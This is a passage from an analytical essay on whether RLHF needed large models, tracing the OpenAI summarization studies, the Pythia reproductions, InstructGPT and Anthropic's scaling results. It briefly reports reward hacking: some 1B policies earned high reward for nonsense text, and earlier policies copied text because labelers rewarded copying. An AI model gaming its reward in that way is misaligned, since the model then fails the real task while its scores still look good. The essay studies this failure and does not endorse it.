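| Labelers | Scale AI freelancers with short instructions and example comparisons | About 80 contractors with paid training and regular feedback |
| Labelers' task | Pick the best of four | Pick the better of two and give a confidence |
| Timing of labels | Continuous, during RL | Large batches, between training runs |
| Number of labels | 60,000 | 64,832 |
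| RL algorithm | PPO, with policy and value function in one network | PPO, with separate networks |

The number of labels hardly changed, so it cannot explain the difference. The starting point probably explains some of it, since Ziegler and colleagues saw far less copying when they ran RL from a supervised summarizer instead of plain GPT-2. But most of that model's Reddit summaries were still inaccurate, so a better starting point alone did not produce good summaries. The shorter 48-token limit may also have helped, since it leaves little room for copying whole sentences.

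In 2020, RL reduced copying in the larger model and increased it in the smaller one. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. RL lowered this share from 48.9% to 46.0% at 6.7B and raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% at 1.3B. On news articles, the share fell from 56.9% to 51.2% for the larger model and rose from 59.5% to 64.8% for the smaller one. This gives some support to the idea that a weaker model copies because it paraphrases badly. But the effect is small, and it could come from either the policy or the reward model, since both differed in size.

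### Labelers who agreed with the researchers

In 2020, labelers began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In the main task, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and discuss disagreements with them. The researchers had time for this training and checking because they collected labels in batches.

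Raw agreement rates from the two studies are not comparable, because guessing alone produces 25% agreement on four options and 50% on two. The usual correction is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Pair of judges | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
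|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

Using the 46% from the 2019 paper's main text would raise the first corrected figure to 0.28. The 2020 figures involving researchers come from pairs of summaries by the 1.3B supervised model. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correction. Stiennon and colleagues also excluded cases where either judge was indifferent, which raises their numbers somewhat.

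Even the least favorable comparison of these figures, 0.28 against 0.46, shows a large improvement. The researchers agreed with one another about as well in both years, which suggests judging summaries had not become easier. The labelers had moved much closer to the researchers' standard.

The labels were still noisy, but reward models generally got worse when Stiennon and colleagues dropped low-confidence labels, and did not improve when they left out the workers who agreed least with others. On a subset with several labels per comparison, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. This fits the view that the labelers' shared habit of rewarding copying, rather than random error, caused the problems in 2019.

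The new reward models showed no obvious sign of that habit. The 1.3B reward model preferred the poster's summary to the first three sentences of the post 63% of the time, and the 6.7B one did so 56% of the time, whereas the 2019 labelers had almost always chosen the copied sentences. Both reward models were biased towards longer summaries, which probably narrowed these margins.

### What a larger reward model would have bought

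Stiennon and colleagues measured gains of 1.8 points of accuracy per doubling of model size and 1.1 per doubling of data. At those rates, increasing model size from GPT-2's 774 million parameters to 1.3 billion (0.75 doublings) would add roughly 1.3 points, and increasing it to 6.7 billion (3.1 doublings) would add roughly 5.6. The few thousand extra labels would add about 0.1.

The two reward models used in the main experiments roughly follow this rule. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, the smaller reward model matched labelers' choices 65.8% of the time and the larger one 70.8%, a difference of 5 points where the rule predicts 4.3. Labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time on the same kind of pairs, so the larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler could. Agreement was lower on pairs from the 6.7B feedback model. The smaller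 and larger reward models matched labelers 57.4% and 62.3% of the time, and labelers matched each other 60.4% of the time.

The rule applies only roughly to the 2019 study. Its slope comes from one family of models with similar pretraining and one set of labels. GPT-2 was pretrained on different text, and the 2019 reward model started from the plain language model instead of a trained summarizer. More importantly, accuracy here means how well the reward model predicts the labelers' choices. The 2019 labelers rewarded copying, so a larger, more accurate reward model could have trained the policy to copy more reliably.

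The 2019 results also left open whether a reward model the size of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 could detect a swapped name. Stiennon and colleagues tested something close to this by reversing the roles of the people in a summary. The 1.3B reward model scored the original higher about 93% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so about 97% of the time. A model less than twice GPT-2's size could therefore detect this error after training on good labels. A 774-million-parameter model would probably have had some ability to detect it too, though neither study tested this.

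The larger reward model did worse on a test that compared a summary consisting of the post's title with one that repeated the title twice. The 1.3B model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, but the 6.7B model did so only 58% of the time.

### What the two studies can say about size

The project's first supervised summarizer had 750 million parameters, almost exactly the size of the 2019 model. Labelers judged its summaries in about 10,800 comparisons, a sixth of the total. But the paper reports no RL run at that size, which would have distinguished the limits of GPT-2 from those of the 2019 recipe.

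From 1.3B to 6.7B parameters, the feedback models gained 0.40 in log-odds against the reference summaries, or 0.17 per doubling. If that slope continued downwards, a 774-million-parameter model trained in the same way would beat the reference summaries about 58% of the time, still well ahead of the 13B supervised model. This estimate assumes that the capability gate is smooth. If there were a threshold just below 1.3 billion parameters, the model would do much worse.

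The finished models clearly improved with size, but that does not mean larger models gained more from feedback. The news articles offer a small test of whether they did. Labelers rated summaries of the articles by models trained only on Reddit posts and by base models given a few good examples in their prompts.

| Average rating on news articles (1 to 7) | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 4.11 | 4.60 |
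| Supervised on Reddit | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 4.86 | 5.25 |

From the smaller model size to the larger, the gain over the supervised model grew from 0.60 to 0.84 points, while the gain over the base model shrank from 0.75 to 0.65. Whether the larger model benefited more from feedback therefore depends on the baseline. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which labelers rated more highly. The comparison covers only two sizes, on a task that none of these models had trained on. Later experiments on general assistants covered a wider range of sizes.

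Small models were also good enough to generate summaries for labelers to compare. Only about 7.5% of the comparisons included a summary from a 6.7B model. The rest used summaries written by people or generated by models with at most 1.3B parameters. The 6.7B policy still reached its 70% win rate using a reward model trained on these comparisons.

The 2020 study shows that RLHF for summarization did not need a GPT-3-scale model, since a model with less than 1% of GPT-3's compute was enough. It doesn't rule out a minimum model size somewhere below 1.3 billion parameters. Better labeling seems a more likely explanation for most of the change since 2019 than the increase from 774 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but the starting point, the pretraining text and the algorithm also changed, and no run isolates the effect of any of these changes.

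### Reproductions on open models

OpenAI released its comparisons, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later used them to repeat the experiment with Pythia, a family of open language models. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they rebuilt the whole procedure at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds at each size. They used the same learning rate throughout, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had searched for good settings at each stage.

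The reward models' accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose from 62.8% at 1B to 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. The average gain was about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, close to OpenAI's figure of 1.8, and most of it came between 1B and 2.8B. Huang and colleagues also compared the reward models' choices with those of GPT-3.5. The 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time, but the 1B model agreed less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with its 63% accuracy on human labels.

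The final summaries also improved with size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. RL produced longer summaries, which GPT-3.5 seemed to rate higher, but the RL models beat the supervised ones at every summary length. The base model would have chosen most of the same tokens as the fine-tuned models, and the changes were concentrated at the beginning and end of the summaries. This fits the view that RLHF mainly reweights what a model can already write.

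At 1B, two of the four runs failed. Their summaries beat the references less than 20% of the time and included strings of words run together without spaces. Yet both runs had received higher reward than the others, even after subtracting the KL penalty. RL had increased the reward as intended, but the reward model had scored nonsense highly. The two policies' KL divergences from their starting points were about 50 and 85 nats, compared with 18 for OpenAI's 1.3B model with the same penalty coefficient.

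OpenAI's success at 1.3B suggests that tuning matters, although this result could also be read as a capability threshold around one billion parameters, with the reward model as the weak part. Stiennon and colleagues trained 3 to 10 reward models with different seeds and kept the best, while Huang and colleagues deliberately reported every seed, including the failures.

More recent work suggests that a better algorithm can make RLHF work on a 1B model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO, a standard RL method, with SignCert-PO, which is designed to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The table shows their win rates on TL;DR, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model.

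| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 28.6% | 87.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 78.5% | 89.0% |

The larger model leads by 2.8 in log-odds with the standard method, but by only 0.8 with the more robust one. Changing the algorithm therefore removes most of the apparent benefit of size in the first row. The 6.9B policy also trained against a reward model that started from the 1B model, and it still improved on its supervised version, which had a win rate of 46.4%. A small reward model was evidently good enough to improve a large policy, even with the standard method.

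The comparison between model sizes is not entirely fair. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the 6.9B experiment and judged the results, while the 1B model was trained on preferences from a different AI model, Skywork. The 6.9B results also come from a single run.

Win rates in these experiments depend heavily on the judge. The same 1B models trained with SignCert-PO had an average win rate of 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, 60.0% with Skywork, and 43.7% with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The highest and lowest are 1.5 apart in log-odds, about twice the gap between OpenAI's 1.3B feedback model and its 13B supervised model. Comparing win rates across papers to see how the gain varies with model size would therefore mostly measure differences between the judges.

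Comparisons within one paper are safer, and they show how much the training method matters at a fixed model size. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) compares methods that start from the same 2.8B Pythia model and the same human comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. The supervised model beat the reference summaries 48.5% of the time, about what you would expect from a model trained to imitate them. PPO raised this to 57.3%, direct preference optimization to 61.2%, and the paper's own method to 68.1%. In log-odds, these gains over the supervised model range from 0.35 to 0.82. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the true range may be narrower. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also reports higher win rates for new training objectives than for their baselines, at both 2.8B and 6.9B.

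*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) compares ways of running preference fine-tuning on TL;DR, using a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, about half as many as the GPT-2 model used in 2019. Its method achieved a better combination of win rate and closeness to the original model than the standard alternatives. Preference fine-tuning evidently has enough effect at that size for researchers to tell good methods from bad ones, although ranking the methods doesn't show how much any of them improved on the supervised model.

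## 2022: the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model preferred to GPT-3

The models of 2019 and 2020 were each trained on a single task. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to train InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that would follow whatever instructions OpenAI's customers typed. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is evidence against RLHF needing a model anywhere near the larger size. But the original GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and the test was mostly open-ended writing.

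### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. OpenAI chose these contractors partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement.

| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
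|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| RL | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers were people trying out earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations.

Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so the 33,207 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, compared with about 65,000 in the 2020 summarization study. The increase in information is smaller than the increase in comparisons, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

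Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, or 0.45 after correcting for chance. The corrected figure for the 2020 labelers was 0.44, so agreement was about the same even though the 2022 tasks were much more varied.

All three InstructGPT models trained against the same 6B reward model, and PPO's value function also had 6 billion parameters at every policy size. A 175B reward model might fit the labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable, and in early experiments 6B reward models produced equally strong policies. Because the same reward model scored all three models, differences between them mostly reflect how well each could write answers. This makes InstructGPT a cleaner test of model size than the 2020 study, in which the reward model grew along with the policy.

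During RL, each model wrote 256,000 answers. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the usual objective to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining:

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + γ log π(z).

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, β is 0.02 and γ is 27.8. The new term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers also trained models without this term, and labelers liked both versions about equally.

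The SFT models in the comparisons were trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while RL started from models trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The gap between SFT and InstructGPT therefore includes the effect of this small difference in supervised training as well as the effect of preferences.

### Win rates at three sizes

Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model, using prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Ouyang and colleagues graph the results for every size but print win rates mainly for the largest models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the graph to express each improvement as an equivalent increase in model size. By their reading, adding a good prompt to GPT-3 helped more than making it 130 times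 larger. Going from prompting to SFT helped more than a 30-fold increase in size, and going from SFT to RL helped more than a 130-fold increase.

The 1.3B model trained on preferences did better than the 175B model trained only on demonstrations. This comparison is more informative than the one with plain GPT-3 because both models had learned from the same demonstrations. If RLHF did little below some threshold between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, the small InstructGPT model would have scored about the same as a 1.3B model trained only on demonstrations, and would have lost to the 175B one.

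It is harder to say whether the gain from SFT to RL grows with model size. At 175B, InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time, a gain of 1.01 in log-odds. The 1.3B InstructGPT won at least half its comparisons with the same 175B SFT model, so its gain over the 1.3B SFT model was at least as large as the gap between the two SFT models. The gain can have grown with size only if that gap was below 1.01, which would mean that the 1.3B SFT model won more than 27% of its comparisons with the 175B one. These results are consistent with modest growth or none.

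The same figures imply that InstructGPT gained at most about 1.0 in log-odds as it grew from 1.3B to 175B parameters. That is just over seven doublings, so the gain was at most about 0.14 per doubling. The summarization models of 2020 gained 0.17 per doubling over a much narrower range of sizes.

### A base model no more expensive than GPT-2

Pretraining the 1.3B GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.7% of what the largest GPT-3 used. OpenAI had already trained a model of similar size, the 1.5B version of GPT-2, by February 2019.

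OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, and estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The blogger dynomight collected four. The lowest, 1.9 × 10^20, wrongly assumes that GPT-2 was trained on only one pass through its data. Another, 2.5 × 10^21, comes from a model of the same size that DeepMind trained on a larger dataset. dynomight settled on roughly 10^21.

The hardware gives a more direct estimate. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, cite GPT-2's developers for a training time of 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the same figures in a note that Willison (2026) quotes, along with a price of $8 an hour for each processor. Google charged that price for a board of four chips, so the 32 processors were probably boards. Google rated each board at 420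 trillion operations per second, so 32 of them at full speed for 168 hours would perform 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Training runs of that period often reached 20% to 40% of full speed, which gives 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^21. If the processors were single chips, the total would be about a quarter of that.

The best estimate is therefore about 2 × 10^21, though anything from 0.5 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21 is possible. At the best estimate, GPT-2 would have read about 216 billion tokens. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimates that its training text, WebText, holds roughly 10 billion tokens, so GPT-2 would have gone through it more than 20 times. That is plausible, but the actual number of passes is unknown.

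| Base model | Use | Pretraining operations | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774M | The RLHF experiments of 2019 | About 1 × 10^21, if it read as many tokens as the 1.5B model | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | None of the RLHF experiments described so far | About 2 × 10^21 | 0.6% |
| GPT-3, 1.3B | Smallest InstructGPT | 2.3 × 10^21 | 0.7% |
| GPT-3, 6B | Reward model for every InstructGPT | 1.1 × 10^22 | 3% |
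| GPT-3, 175B | Largest InstructGPT | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% |

The base model for the 1.3B InstructGPT thus took about as much compute to train as GPT-2, which OpenAI had finished in 2019. Even with the highest estimate for the 1.3B model and the lowest for GPT-2, the 1.3B model took only about five times as much compute, while the largest GPT-3 took more than a hundred times as much as the 1.3B model. RLHF therefore did not have to wait for GPT-3's training compute, at least if success means that people prefer the answers.

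The two base models may differ in capability despite similar training compute. GPT-2 was trained on many passes over a small collection of web pages, while GPT-3 was trained on a far larger and more varied collection, and models generally learn more from fresh text than from repeated text. The small InstructGPT model was also trained with a reward model that took about five times as much pretraining compute as the largest GPT-2. The 1.3B summarizer of 2020 beat its reference summaries with a reward model of its own size, so a larger one is not always necessary, but no one tested a 1.3B reward model on InstructGPT's wider range of tasks. If the larger reward model was necessary here, pretraining it still took only 3% of GPT-3's compute.

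### How much a good prompt achieved

Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often continues an instruction instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, the 175B model produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A user in 2020 or 2021 who got more assignments instead of a story would have reworded the request or added examples.

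Ouyang and colleagues tested a version of this remedy. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and proposed their two best prefixes for customers' prompts. The team then chose the prefix that led GPT-3 to the highest reward-model score. This was itself a light form of preference optimization, since the reward model was trained on the labelers' rankings.

As calculated in the first section, that opening accounts for about half of the 175B InstructGPT model's log-odds gain over plain GPT-3, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 65% at the extremes of the win rates' margins of error. Writing the opening, an hour's work, therefore provided much of what looked like the benefit of two further stages of training.

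Other comparisons from the same study suggest that the prompt made less difference. The versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0 did about as well as the prompted GPT-3, yet InstructGPT beat them nearly 80% of the time and beat the prompted GPT-3 only 71% of the time. The FLAN and T0 data leaned towards classification and short answers, which may have given labelers a particular reason to prefer InstructGPT to those models, but "about half" is still only approximate.

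Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a better prompt. That prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it, and InstructGPT's training on demonstrations and human preferences has to account for the rest.

### Who wrote the test, and who judged it

The main test used prompts that customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models. Those customers had learned to give direct instructions, which favored InstructGPT over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3. These tend to set up a pattern for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names with the third entry missing. The results were much the same, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The way customers phrased their requests evidently did not produce the main result.

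A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the result did not depend on the tastes of one particular group. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

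The kind of task matters more for the capability question. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The quality of a product advertisement or a list of ways to regain enthusiasm for one's career varies by degrees, and for such tasks the first section's bell-curve calculation predicts similar gains for weak and strong models. The 1.3B model's gains might have looked very different on a test of arithmetic problems.

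Part of InstructGPT's lead over the SFT models may also reflect a preference for longer answers. The SFT models were trained to imitate answers written by labelers, which averaged only 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, so they would tend to be brief. In the 2020 study, length explained about a third of the larger feedback model's lead over the supervised one. Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust their win rates for length.

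### Truthfulness

Win rates reflect an overall impression, and labelers may not notice a false statement. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness more directly, with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues used specially trained models to score the answers. The table shows the share of truthful answers, followed in brackets by the share that were both truthful and informative. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative.

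| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31% (19%) | 22% (19%) | 28% (25%) |
| SFT | 32% (27%) | 44% (25%) | 52% (27%) |
| RL-only | 55% (52%) | 59% (57%) | 76% (75%) |
| InstructGPT | 30% (29%) | 48% (46%) | 71% (69%) |

The 1.3B InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model it started from, but more of its answers were both truthful and informative. At the larger sizes, InstructGPT did far better than GPT-3 on both measures. InstructGPT's log-odds of giving a truthful and informative answer were higher than those of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model by 0.1 at 1.3B, 0.9 at 6B and 1.8 at 175B. Taken alone, these figures suggest a capability threshold somewhere between 1.3 and 6 billion parameters.

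The 1.3B model did better when trained with RL alone, without the pretraining updates. It gained 1.1 in log-odds over SFT, and its share of truthful answers rose well above GPT-3's. Adding pretraining updates removed most of that improvement in the small model but little in the large one, possibly because a large model has enough capacity both to keep predicting web text, including its misconceptions, and to answer questions carefully, while a small model has to trade one against the other. That would put small models at a disadvantage in retaining both abilities at once, but it would not mean that RLHF had no effect on them.

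Even the growth in the RL-only gains, from 1.1 at 1.3B to 2.1 at 175B, depends on the prompt. With a prompt that combined example questions with an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the gains were 2.2 at the smallest size and 1.7 at the largest. The larger model declined to answer more often, so its answers were 94% truthful but only 59% both truthful and informative. Whether larger models benefited more from RLHF here therefore depends partly on how one values a refusal.

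### Preferred answers and new abilities

A model can become much more pleasant to use without gaining new capabilities. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced InstructGPT, suggests that training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts. The reason it gives is that fine-tuning uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves limited room for teaching new skills.

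An experiment by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, helps separate the two kinds of improvement. They asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, at four sizes, to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence containing up to ten. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly, so better style could not raise the score. The parameter counts are estimates by EleutherAI, an open research group, because OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the models it sold.

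| Words removed correctly | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

GPT-3's odds of success rose by a factor of 56 between 1.3B and 175B parameters. Fine-tuning changed accuracy little at any size, and at 6.7B accuracy fell. The one clear gain was at 1.3B, where the odds more than doubled but accuracy rose only from about 1% to 2.5%. As in the first section's worked example, a sizable multiplier on the odds adds little accuracy when the starting rate is that low.

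The 1.3B InstructGPT model, whose writing people preferred to GPT-3's, was about 14 times less likely than the 175B InstructGPT model to carry out a simple edit correctly. These findings are compatible because labelers mostly compared open-ended answers, and few prompts required that kind of precision. The editing experiment is limited because it covers one artificial task and because, according to OpenAI, the InstructGPT models available to customers were trained with a slightly different method from those in the paper, though with the same human feedback.

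Scheurer and colleagues ran this test because they wanted to train models on written criticism instead of comparisons. In their method, they give a model its own output and a person's comments, have it write revisions, and then fine-tune a model on the best ones. This requires a model that can act on the comments, and they judged that only the 175B models did so often enough. They applied the method to those models with criticism of only 100 summaries, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time.

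This way of using human feedback probably did have to wait for a model close to GPT-3 scale. By contrast, a model can learn from comparisons without processing the reasons for people's preferences, as long as it produces answers that differ in quality and a reward model can score them. The capability a model needs therefore depends on the form of the feedback, and the comparisons OpenAI chose require relatively little.

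The evidence that InstructGPT generalized beyond its fine-tuning data comes mainly from the largest model. At least 96% of that data was in English and very little was code, yet the 175B model often followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated this with selected examples but did not measure it. In one example, they asked about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 wrote multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right. But GPT-3 answered that question properly about half the time, so fine-tuning had mostly made an existing behavior more reliable. A smaller base model that rarely explained code correctly would have had less of this ability for fine-tuning to strengthen.

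### Was RLHF worth more than a hundredfold increase in size?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution." They added that investing in aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones.

The evidence supports the comparison for those customers' tasks. The 1.3B InstructGPT model beat GPT-3, a model 130 times its size, whether or not GPT-3 was given the good prompt. As Davidson and colleagues read the results, it also beat the 175B SFT model. Fine-tuning took much less compute than pretraining, so the investment advice made sense for a company that already had a 175B model.

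But comparing fine-tuning with added size also depends on how much size helps. Plain GPT-3 improved only slowly at following instructions as it grew. The good prompt lifted the 1.3B GPT-3 above the plain 175B model, so by this measure prompting also helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. InstructGPT could beat a model so much larger as much because base models of every size were weak at following instructions as because RLHF was powerful.

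Davidson and colleagues multiplied the benefits of SFT and RL to estimate that InstructGPT's training was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute. This assumes that the two gains still multiply beyond the measured range. Testing that would require training a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters and showing that, even when prompted, it did no better than the 175B SFT model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that preference win rates overstate the benefit, and they found no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

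On word removal, RLHF is worth almost no increase in model size. Making GPT-3 130 times larger raised its accuracy from 1.1% to 38.5%, while fine-tuning the largest model lowered its accuracy slightly. No single conversion between RLHF and model size can therefore cover both this task and writing advertisements.

Human feedback on the specific task can matter more than model size or general instruction-following. Scheurer and colleagues also had people compare model summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. The 175B GPT-3 won 19% of these comparisons and the 175B InstructGPT won 35%. In an earlier study, the 1.3B model that OpenAI trained in 2020 on human feedback about Reddit summaries won 61%. The studies used different judges and instructions, and the later one covered only 100 posts, so the exact gap is unreliable. Even so, the 1.3B model, trained on 65,000 comparisons for this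 one task, seems to have done considerably better than a general assistant more than 100 times its size, for which summarization made up about 4% of the prompts.

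## 2021 to 2025: experiments that varied model size

OpenAI trained InstructGPT at only three sizes, and its results suggest that RLHF's benefit could have grown modestly with model size or not grown. Other researchers have applied one recipe to wider ranges of model sizes, and their findings seem to conflict. Some found that fine-tuning lowered the test scores of small models and raised those of large ones, while others found that larger models gained less. The studies differ in what they counted as a gain and in whether they trained larger policies with larger reward models.

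### One recipe at seven sizes

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied RLHF to seven language models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model was about four times the size of the next smaller one. One had roughly 800 million parameters, close to the size of the GPT-2 model used in the 2019 experiments, and the largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3.

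The researchers gave a 52B model a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful assistant, then trained models of every size to match the prompted model's next-token probabilities, rather than training them on written demonstrations. Crowdworkers then chatted, mostly with 52B models, and chose between two replies at each turn. They usually picked the more helpful reply, but picked the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. Most of the experiments used about 140,000 of these comparisons.

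Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. Agreement was about as low in OpenAI's 2019 study, yet RLHF worked for Anthropic. Although the tasks differed, this is further evidence that the labelers' shared shortcut, rather than random disagreement, harmed the 2019 summaries.

Crowdworkers also compared the finished models, and RLHF improved even those with about a billion parameters or fewer, more than fifty times smaller than the largest. Bai and colleagues had reason to expect problems at those sizes, because they had trained the reward models almost entirely on replies from 52B models, and small models' replies are quite different.

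The size of the improvement is more informative. The researchers expressed preferences as Elo ratings, the chess scale on which 174 points equal one unit of log-odds. Ratings before and after RLHF rose roughly in parallel as models got larger, so RLHF added about the same log-odds at every size. On this measure, RLHF had no size threshold, even in models as small as GPT-2.

Training curves showed the same pattern. When all seven policies trained against the same 52B reward model, reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence at about the same rate for each. In the first section's bell-curve calculation, that rate depends only on how much the rewards of a model's answers vary, so rewards apparently varied about as much among the small models' answers as among the large models'. Bai and colleagues suggested that a large model's RLHF result could be predicted from its starting score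 and a run on a small model.

The small models were harder to train, though, and some of their runs became unstable and ended early. The researchers trained the larger models for longer because their training was more robust. That difference should have favored the large models, so the parallel lines are stronger evidence against a minimum model size.

### A tax on small models and a bonus for large ones

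On zero-shot benchmarks, however, RLHF lowered the scores of Bai and colleagues' small models and raised those of their 13B and 52B models. The scores were average accuracy on seven tests of general knowledge, science questions, trivia and story completion, with no worked examples in the prompt. The largest of the small models had about 3 billion parameters, so the crossover lies between 3 and 13 billion. The researchers put it at about 10 billion.

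At 13B and 52B parameters, RLHF improved zero-shot scores on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual knowledge. When the prompt included examples, the large models scored about the same with and without RLHF. The zero-shot gain therefore seems to come mostly from a better understanding of what a question requires, which examples also provide, rather than from added knowledge.

Two other tests followed the same trend. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, RLHF helped the large models, and the gain grew with size, but RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap between answering without examples and answering with fifty. The researchers also applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using feedback that contained almost no programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, RLHF made small models worse and large ones better. The 3B code model was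 left out of this comparison because its training was unstable. Adding a couple of coding examples to the prompt raised the code models' scores slightly more than RLHF did.

Anthropic's explanation is that large models fine-tune more efficiently and forget less of what they already know. One of its reward-model experiments suggests that small models have to give up more of one skill to learn another. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight reduced the 13M-parameter model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but reduced the 52B model's by only 1.5%.

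In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models." They later cited the alignment tax as a case where researchers may have needed models near the state of the art to learn the right lesson. This argument for waiting for larger models holds for benchmark scores under this recipe, but not for crowdworkers' preferences, where results from small models would have supported roughly the right conclusion.

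Several features of the recipe may also have made the tax look larger or more abrupt than it had to be. The multiple-choice prompts listed the possible answers, which helps large models and hurts small ones, and the researchers cautioned that this can misleadingly suggest a sudden jump. They also noted that feedback on 52B models' replies may have suited the large models better. They did not mix pretraining text into RL, a step that had largely reversed the drops in InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

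### Thresholds that moved

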